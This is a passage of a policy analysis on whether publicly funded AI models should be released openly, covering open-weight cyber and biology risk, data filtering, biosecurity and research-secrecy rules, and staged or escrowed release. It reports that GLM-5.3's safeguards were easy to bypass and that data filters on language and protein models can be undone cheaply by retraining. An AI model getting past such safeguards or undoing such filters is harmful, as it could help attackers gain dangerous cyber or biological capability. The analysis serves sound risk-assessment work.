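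*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The Anthropic researchers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get past. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in such findings, but the Japanese result and Epoch AI's point the same way.

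This episode gives a rare check on T. If a government had required the release of a model like Mythos Preview in April, the release would have come less than five months before a nearly equal open model. It would still have harmed security, because defenders used those months to look for vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access, helped them find more than 10,000 in critical software.

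There is much less evidence that open models have caused harm than that they could. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In an experiment, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. No one has published a count of real attacks with open models that would let a funder estimate h.

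Hardware requirements keep some people from misusing these models. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. This protection is temporary. Epoch AI has found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match a frontier model's performance within a year.

### OpenAI's test of its own open model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to the level of danger OpenAI calls "High," which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

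*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who had more than $1 million of computing time but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They retrained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had rated below "High", and three open models from Chinese companies.

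In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. Outside testers at the non-profit SecureBio found the altered model about 3 to 5 points ahead of a DeepSeek model with web access. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test where either could succeed, and neither could complete the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add only a little risk.

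OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models the way it retrained gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and most of its tests measured ability on practice problems. OpenAI's paper warns that a series of small steps could still take open models to a dangerous level. On one set of biology questions, the best open and closed models were already within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

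The hacking result was also soon out of date. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 had completed an entire simulated attack. A funder that relied on OpenAI's 2025 findings to approve a release in 2026 would have greatly underestimated both the baseline for open models and attackers' ability.

Most funders could not afford this test for every model. A $1 million attack budget would equal about a quarter of the computing award in the EU's first competition. It makes more sense to run cheaper comparisons with other open models first and pay for a full test only if the model leads them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with existing tools.

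### Filtering dangerous data before training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their strong filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed 8.4% of the documents used in the main phase of training. A more selective version had a small classifier check the flagged documents, and used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

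The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests but knew far less about the filtered subject. Their knowledge of it stayed low through 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words), more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could resist. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question.

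Filtering makes misuse harder, but not much more expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing O'Brien's safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time. An attacker would also need suitable data and some skill, and these requirements probably protect against casual misuse better than the price does. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and found that the model's biology scores were about what would be expected from its general ability.

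Filtering dangerous material out of training data suits public funding in one respect, because funders often pay for the training run and can ask for filtering in the call for proposals. They can't add it later without paying for the run again. A funder would have to exempt projects that need the filtered material, such as a model for virologists, and it should be most reluctant to require the release of those projects' weights.

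### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are models trained on the sequences or structures of proteins and genes. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein or to design a new one. University laboratories build many of them with public grants, and developers usually publish the weights. The models are small compared with language models, so outsiders can run and alter them cheaply.

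Some developers already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, tested this approach by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. At the largest size, the filter lowered the average correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral data, while the results for 186 non-viral sets hardly changed. The filter had a greater effect on larger models because unfiltered models learn more about viruses as they get larger. But most of the loss in mutation prediction came from one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference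 for some others.

The researchers then retrained the filtered models and recovered nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took an estimated $47 to $79 of processor time. Their tests measured prediction, and making a dangerous virus takes several more steps that need a laboratory and practical skill.

T is especially uncertain for specialised biology tools. Many companies compete to publish the best general language model, so someone will probably match a funded one soon. A biology tool may have only two or three serious rivals, and if a grant pays for the only tool that can do something, an equal open model might not appear for years. But much of the sequence data is public, so a well-equipped group could build its own version. A rule that every funded result must be open therefore deserves more scrutiny for these tools than for chatbots, and it may conflict with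 the biosecurity rules on the same grant.

### Who restriction delays

Withholding a model delays defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that the delay should be counted separately for each group. A state agency may steal the weights, use a foreign model or build its own, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have no alternative to a released model.

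In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers get an adequate substitute for an unreleased model after about 1.05 years on average, and defenders after about 1.43 years. Within one year, attackers would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 points for attackers and 50 for defenders. But release adds nearly 100 points for people who would misuse the model only if it were easy to get, because they would have almost no access otherwise.

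Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, the share for permanent control rose to 32.3%, nearly equal to the share for safeguarded open weights. These shares are not probabilities. They mainly show that neither side can win the argument without measuring who would get access and how soon.

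One documented case supports the defenders' side. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards on US frontier models kept those models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its defenses in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

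Papadatos seems right about organisations with few technical staff, and the Firefox experiment suggests that attackers can exploit even a published fix before users install it. Delangue's argument is stronger for people who write and maintain software, who can use a model to find a flaw before anyone attacks it. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, but finding flaws only helps if someone fixes them.

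Researchers benefit too, including the government's own. UK AISI's Model Transparency team, for example, needs access to weights for some of its work. Open models also give users, including attackers, a cheaper alternative to closed ones. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, the open GLM-5.2 cost UK AISI $6.12 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

Chinese companies have already published models more capable than most publicly funded ones. A European or Korean funder can't lower the risk from those models by keeping a weaker model closed, and would only deprive its own hospitals and universities of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and no one can reverse a release.

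### Which publicly funded models come close

Most publicly funded general models have been too weak for required release to affect security much. In August 2026, every model in South Korea's contest scored lower on the Artificial Analysis index than GLM-5.2 had two months earlier. T for the Korean models would be about zero even if the index changed slightly between the two dates. The same is likely true of Apertus and similar university projects.

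The next projects, South Korea's frontier model and EUROPA, will have more computing power. If either model only matches the best open model at the time, releasing it will add little risk. A model would have to be several months ahead of those from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot for T to be large, and neither project's developers have shown that they can build one.

Specialised models are more likely to lead. Apart from biological tools, the clearest candidates are systems that find security flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the AI Cyber Challenge, in which the US government works with AI companies on systems to protect critical software, and warns that tools for finding flaws can also help attackers. A funder would learn little about such a system from a general score.

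A funded project can also start a line of models that becomes dangerous much later. The GLM series began in a research group at Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, which released the first model in March 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). The developers kept publishing weights as the models improved, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model probably the most capable open-weight one in the world at its release. This would have been hard to predict from the 2021 model, so a duty to publish "all future versions" could easily have been accepted at the start, even though it would have been very hard to justify by 2026.

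A funder can cheaply compare its model with the best open one. At UK AISI's estimated price of $46 a run, ten attempts at "The Last Ones" with each model would cost about $920 if both were priced like GLM-5.2. The funder would also need people who can run and interpret the test, and a biology project would need different tests. The funder should repeat the comparison just before release, because a model that led the open ones when training ended may no longer lead two months later.

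## Rules that limit or stage release

A funder that wants to hold back a dangerous result can build on existing rules. Public research funding comes with terms that limit what recipients may buy, make, share or publish, and some agreements also require openness. Officials wrote most of these limits for laboratories and papers, so they only partly suit model weights.

### Classified or open

In September 1985 President Reagan signed NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a US rule that mostly protects openness. It covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, unlike product development that a company keeps secret. Under the rule, as quoted by the National Academies, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted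 "to the maximum extent possible", and an agency that needs to control them for national security must classify them.

Under NSDD-189, an agency that wants to keep fundamental research secret is supposed to classify it, not add a secrecy clause to the grant. This protects researchers because classification is burdensome. An official has to justify it, the team needs security clearances, and foreign students usually have to leave the project. In 2010 the Pentagon's Ashton Carter repeated that the department would place "no other restrictions" on such research, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

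The directive appears to remain in force, but it allows restrictions that Congress has written into statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive's wording left the administration a loophole. Agencies have since introduced "controlled unclassified information", which recipients must protect even though it is not secret. The National Academies think this has made it less clear which research counts as fundamental.

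Newer rules focus on people more than on results. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists disclosure requirements, security training and bans on joining some foreign talent programmes. Since the 2025 defence law, the Pentagon also may not fund universities that do fundamental research with certain listed entities, according to the Association of American Universities. More changes may follow, because the White House called in August 2026 for new ways to safeguard research (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

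A funder that adds its own limit on publication can also make the research subject to export controls. US export rules exempt fundamental research because its results are meant for publication. If a grant lets an official block a paper or model, the results may lose that exemption until the official clears them. The university might then need a licence before a foreign student on the team could work with the model's weights.

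### Dangerous biology

Funders of biology have moved furthest from the 1985 approach. From 2012, US policies required reviews of "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science work that others could readily turn to harm. A 2024 policy merged these reviews with the rules on potential pandemic pathogens. In May 2025, an executive order suspended funding for the most dangerous work and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covered laboratory safety at the time, and the policies did not cover most privately funded research.

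The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist a vaccine, and could have serious consequences for society. A project that only might have such a result needs a review:

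- The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal could meet the definition.
- If it could, a panel of at least five experts at the university weighs risks against benefits and helps to write a plan for reducing the risks.
- A single independent federal body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency.
- If the agency funds the project, the plan becomes a term of the award.

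The federal body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers reported no danger. If funded work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy does not ban publication, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says that officials do not intend to impede it. But a project's plan can include telling a journal about the work before submission and "other information sharing management", and the agency can enforce that plan as a funding term. The policy also lists an "information hazard" among serious consequences, so a reviewer could count the paper itself as part of the danger. Scientists therefore can't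 tell how much they may publish until the terms for their project are settled.

The ban mostly does not cover AI models because it excludes purely computational work, even if researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such a design in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor AI in biology instead.

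This distinction between computing and laboratory work makes sense for preventing accidents, because a computer file can't infect anyone, but it makes less sense for preventing misuse. A university could use a federal grant to train a virus-design model and publish the weights without this review, and people working outside any grant could then make the viruses it designs.

The system set out in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) was not yet running in early December. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, though another passage allows 180 days, which would end in mid-January. NIH does not appear to have issued its own guidance, and projects it has flagged must stay paused until it does. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to the Society of Environmental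 Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

### Orders for synthetic DNA

The government can also restrict a later step in the misuse of a biological model. Building a designed virus requires its genetic material, which laboratories usually order from a company or print on a benchtop machine. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required recipients of federal life-science money to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. The May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

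The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify the customer and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers attested to their own compliance under the old framework, but NIST will test the screening systems under the new one, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Benchtop synthesis machines will have to block any job that a verified system has not authorised. A violation by one researcher can count against the whole institution.

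Screening DNA orders rarely conflicts with open publication, because it restricts purchases and not the release of papers or models. But a funding condition binds only those who accept the money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for checks. Someone with a downloaded model could order from one of these suppliers. NTI wants Congress to require screening by every supplier, and bills in both chambers would do much of this.

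### Controlled data and the models trained on them

NIH limits sharing of some AI models to protect privacy. It holds human genomic data that scientists may use only for an approved project. In 2025 it told them that a generative model trained on these data counts as a derivative of the data, so they may not share it outside the project or keep it afterwards. NIH did this because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone might extract a patient's genetic sequence from the weights.

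Some biosecurity researchers want similar controls based on how dangerous the data are. A 2026 proposal for "biosecurity data levels" is modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Most biological data would stay open, but scientists would need approval for the small share that would most help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, such as measurements linking its mutations to how easily it spreads. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, makes separate recommendations for governing biological data and biological AI tools.

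Filtering a model's training data can be undone by someone who has the excluded data, so restricting access to those data could help. Maiwald and colleagues undid a filter on viral proteins for less than $100, but they had the excluded data. An attacker without them would have a much harder time. Many viral sequences are already public and can't be restricted this way. Access to new measurements made under a grant could be, because the funder can set the access level before the data exist.

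### Conflicting duties in one project

These rules can conflict with a duty to publish. Suppose a British team uses the Isambard supercomputer to train a model on NIH's controlled genomic data. The machine's access terms require users to make all their results freely available, while NIH forbids the team to share the model. If the weights count as a result, the team will break one of the two agreements. It could still publish the paper, because NIH's open-access rule covers articles but not models.

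*Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a 2026 competition run by Innovate UK, part of UKRI, also combines the two kinds of duty. Winners must produce an openly accessible test dataset. On the application form, Innovate UK asks whether the project needs an export licence and whether the research has military uses. It does not score either answer, and the competition page has no explanation of what happens to the open dataset if either answer is yes. A team might win the grant and then find that it can't legally put the dataset online.

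Under Horizon Europe's "as open as possible" rule for data, openness gives way when there is a need to restrict access. A grant could go further by naming the official who decides what to restrict, requiring written reasons within 30 days, and keeping everything else open. The restriction could end after a year unless the official renews it. Without that deadline, a cautious official has little reason to lift it, since a dangerous paper would embarrass them more than a delayed one.

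### What the First Amendment allows

The US Constitution limits funding conditions that compel or forbid speech. The government may decide what it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let it stop federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, because staff could still do so outside the project. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) the Court struck down a rule that groups fighting HIV with federal money must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what a group professed to believe even in its privately funded work.

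Under these cases, the government can probably require researchers to publish the results of a project it funds, because publication is part of what it is paying for. It probably cannot require them to endorse its views on AI safety or stop them from publishing related work that someone else paid for.

The hardest case is a grant that lets an official block a paper about the funded work itself. In 1991 Stanford University refused an NIH contract clause that let officials block publication of preliminary findings from research on an artificial heart device. A federal trial court ruled for Stanford, partly because the standard for blocking a paper was too vague. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, but a funder that reviews AI safety papers under a phrase such as "potentially harmful" could face the same objection.

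A temporary hold on model weights would be easier to defend, especially with written criteria and a deadline, because the team could still publish its ideas. Whether weights are speech is unsettled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't write individual weights or read them for their ideas, though a researcher could argue that scientists now communicate results by sharing models.

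### Testing before release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that the openness of advanced models should depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. A funder could apply this by replacing "the recipient will release the weights" with "the recipient will release the weights if the model passes a test". The test would compare the finished model with the best open models available at the time, because marginal risk depends on that comparison.

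A small test can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose the best open model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a simulated attack and the funded model in 20%. With ten attempts each, the funded model would do no better than the open one about 38% of the time, by chance. With 100 attempts each, this would happen about 3% of the time. UK AISI estimated a cost of $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2. At that rate, the larger test would cost about $9,200 and the smaller one $920.

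The recipient also has a stake in the test result. A university that wants to publish may not look hard for dangerous abilities. A company that would rather sell access to its model benefits if the model fails, because it no longer has to give the weights away. So someone other than the recipient should run the test, and a failed test should trigger another duty, such as giving public hospitals cheap access, so that a company can't profit from a bad result.

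### Delayed and staged release

Staged release gives access to one group at a time. Security experts might get a model first, then researchers, then everyone. Each group can find faults before the next one gets access, and defenders can repair software before attackers get the same tool.

The benefit of delaying a model's release depends on how long its lead over open models will last. If an equally capable open model would appear in six months anyway, a two-month delay avoids about a third of the added harm, assuming the harm would have been steady over that period. A delay longer than six months would not hinder attackers any further and would keep honest users waiting.

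Delaying full release doesn't help if the people with early access do nothing in the meantime. A list of flaws does not protect a hospital that can't install the repairs in time. A copy can also leak from one of the early users, and the more of them there are, the harder it is to trace the leak. The last stage is as irreversible as an immediate release, so a funder should repeat the test before that stage and not treat the end of the waiting period as proof that the model is safe.

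### Structured access

Under structured access, a university could let most researchers query a model through an interface and let a few work with its weights on a secure machine. A reviewer could then check a paper's claims without anyone publishing the model.

If access to a model is restricted, someone has to review applications for as long as the model is in use. If 500 researchers apply each year and each application takes four hours to check, the checks alone take 2,000 hours a year, more than one full-time job. Grants usually end long before researchers stop needing access. Staff under pressure may also approve applicants from well-known universities quickly and leave an unfamiliar laboratory in Kenya waiting for months.

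A model's host can cut off a user. A licence can't replace this control once the weights are public, because it only gives the owner a right to sue people it may never identify. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

### A deposited copy with a release trigger

A deposited copy protects the public if the recipient later fails. The custodian keeps the weights secret until a specified event. Software customers have long made similar arrangements in case a supplier goes out of business. The choice of event matters most:

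| Trigger | Who can check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone | The model may still be dangerous |
| The service has been down for 14 days | Any user | The company keeps a barely working version online |
| An open model matches it on a named test | The tester | No such model may ever appear |
| The company breaks its price cap | A court or arbitrator | The dispute may outlast the model's usefulness |

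Courts often refuse to enforce terms that take something from a company because it has become insolvent, so a release trigger based on the failure of the service is more likely to be enforced than one based on bankruptcy. The agreement should also name who gets the copy, which may be one vetted operator rather than the public.

The deposited file can also be corrupt without anyone noticing for years, so someone should start the model and run a few test questions on it every few months.

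### An open part and a restricted part

A funder can require open release of part of a project's output and let the project choose the terms for the rest. An Innovate UK competition offered up to £4.5 million for datasets that test AI models in health and materials science. Each project must deliver an open package containing a representative sample of the data, the scoring program and instructions for use. It must also deliver the full dataset, but may choose that dataset's licence and access route. A company could therefore sell the full dataset for training while publishing a test that anyone can run. The competition closed in May 2026 and projects could start in September, so it has no results yet.

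The restriction in this case protects a business. The funder ruled out projects that would not produce intellectual property the company could defend. The same division between published and withheld work could also protect safety. A team could publish a general model and withhold the file of changes that makes it good at finding software flaws, or publish a biology model trained without data on dangerous viruses and keep the full version for approved laboratories.

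The main weakness of partial release is that the recipient decides which part to make open. A company that wants to sell its data has a reason to put the easy or unimportant cases in the open part, and outsiders who can't see the rest may not notice. The funder could have an independent reviewer choose the open part at random. This would suit test data but not a dangerous model, where the choice has to depend on which parts are dangerous.

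### Four invented projects

The four projects below each have a different reason to be open and a different reason to be careful. Their terms combine the designs.

| Project | Test | What everyone gets | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian model with 12 billion weights | A two-week check of its fraud messages against those of the best open model | Weights, code and a record of the data within 30 days of training | Nothing |
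| Frontier-scale model, 20 million public processor-hours | Hacking and biology, 100 attempts each, repeated every three months | The paper at once, and the weights when the model no longer leads | The weights until then, with a deposited copy and a hosted service |
| Protein-design model with 3 billion weights | An outside team spends $1,000 trying to undo the data filter | Paper and code, and filtered weights if the filter holds | The full version, for vetted laboratories |
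| Set of 10,000 questions on whether AI systems deceive their users | A review of 200 hidden questions | The method, 500 sample questions and 1,900 retired questions a year | The remaining questions, with a custodian |

A university trains the Latvian model for schools, courts and hospitals. It trails the best open models at everything except Latvian, so its main added risk is better fraud in that language. The pre-release test determines whether Latvian banks get two weeks' warning and an early copy, which they can use to train filters that catch messages written with the model. If the tester misses the deadline, the university may release the model without the result.

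The funder should keep the test only if the banks commit in advance to using the warning, because the university will publish the model whatever the result. If the model enabled $50,000 of fraud a month, as in the earlier example, a two-week delay would prevent only about $25,000 of it, and hospitals would lose two weeks of use.

In one hypothetical case, a company trains a frontier-scale model with 500 billion weights on public machines, using computing time worth $40 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Under the agreement, if tests show that the model is ahead of every open model in hacking or biology, the company keeps the weights and serves the model to public bodies at a capped price. The custodian releases the weights when an open model catches up. After 18 months, the funder must either allow release or publish its reasons for refusing.

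Hosting one copy would cost about $228,000 a year in processor time, less than 1% of the computing award, though heavy use would need more copies.

Under this arrangement, the public gets the weights only after someone else has published an equal model, when they are worth least. Meanwhile, the company earns money from its lead, with public help. The price cap only partly makes up for this serious drawback. A government that funded the model to become independent of foreign suppliers could reduce the drawback further by letting a few ministries run copies on their own secure machines before release. The release would still have some value for hospitals that want to run their own copies and researchers who study how the training went.

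The grant for the protein-design model requires the team to train one version on data that excludes proteins of human viruses. A second version learns from all the data and stays on a secure machine. An outside team then tries to undo the filter by retraining the first version, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their own filter. If the retrained copy does better on viral tasks than any open tool, the filtered weights also stay on the secure machine.

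The new US biology policy would not supply these terms because the project is purely computational, so the funder would have to write them. Once the screening rules take effect, any laboratory that used federal life-science money to make one of the designs would still have to buy its DNA from an approved supplier.

Restricting the full version would burden virologists, especially those in poorer countries, who may be the first to face an outbreak but wait longest to pass foreign vetting. A laboratory in Uganda might wait months for permission, while an attacker with enough money could train a similar model from public sequences. The funder could approve recognised public-health laboratories before an emergency and require a decision within 48 hours during one. If it can't pay for staff to do that, the restriction may cause more deaths than it prevents.

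A safety team writes questions that test whether a model will lie to its user. A custodian keeps most of the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and runs them for anyone who wants to evaluate a model. Each year it publishes 1,900 of the original 9,500 hidden questions, so all of them are public within five years, and the grant pays the team to write replacements. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones has probably been trained on the published ones.

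Scientists may reasonably distrust a test they can't inspect. The reviewers, whom the custodian doesn't choose, partly address this concern by checking a random sample of the hidden questions. If 2% of the questions had wrong answers, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. The reviewers could still miss a subtler fault, such as questions that all describe the same kind of lie.

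The questions can also leak during testing. To test a model that a company hosts, the custodian has to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company could store them. The custodian can ask the company to promise not to keep them, or run the test on a machine that neither side can read alone. Neither method is perfect, so the custodian should retire a question sooner if many companies have seen it.
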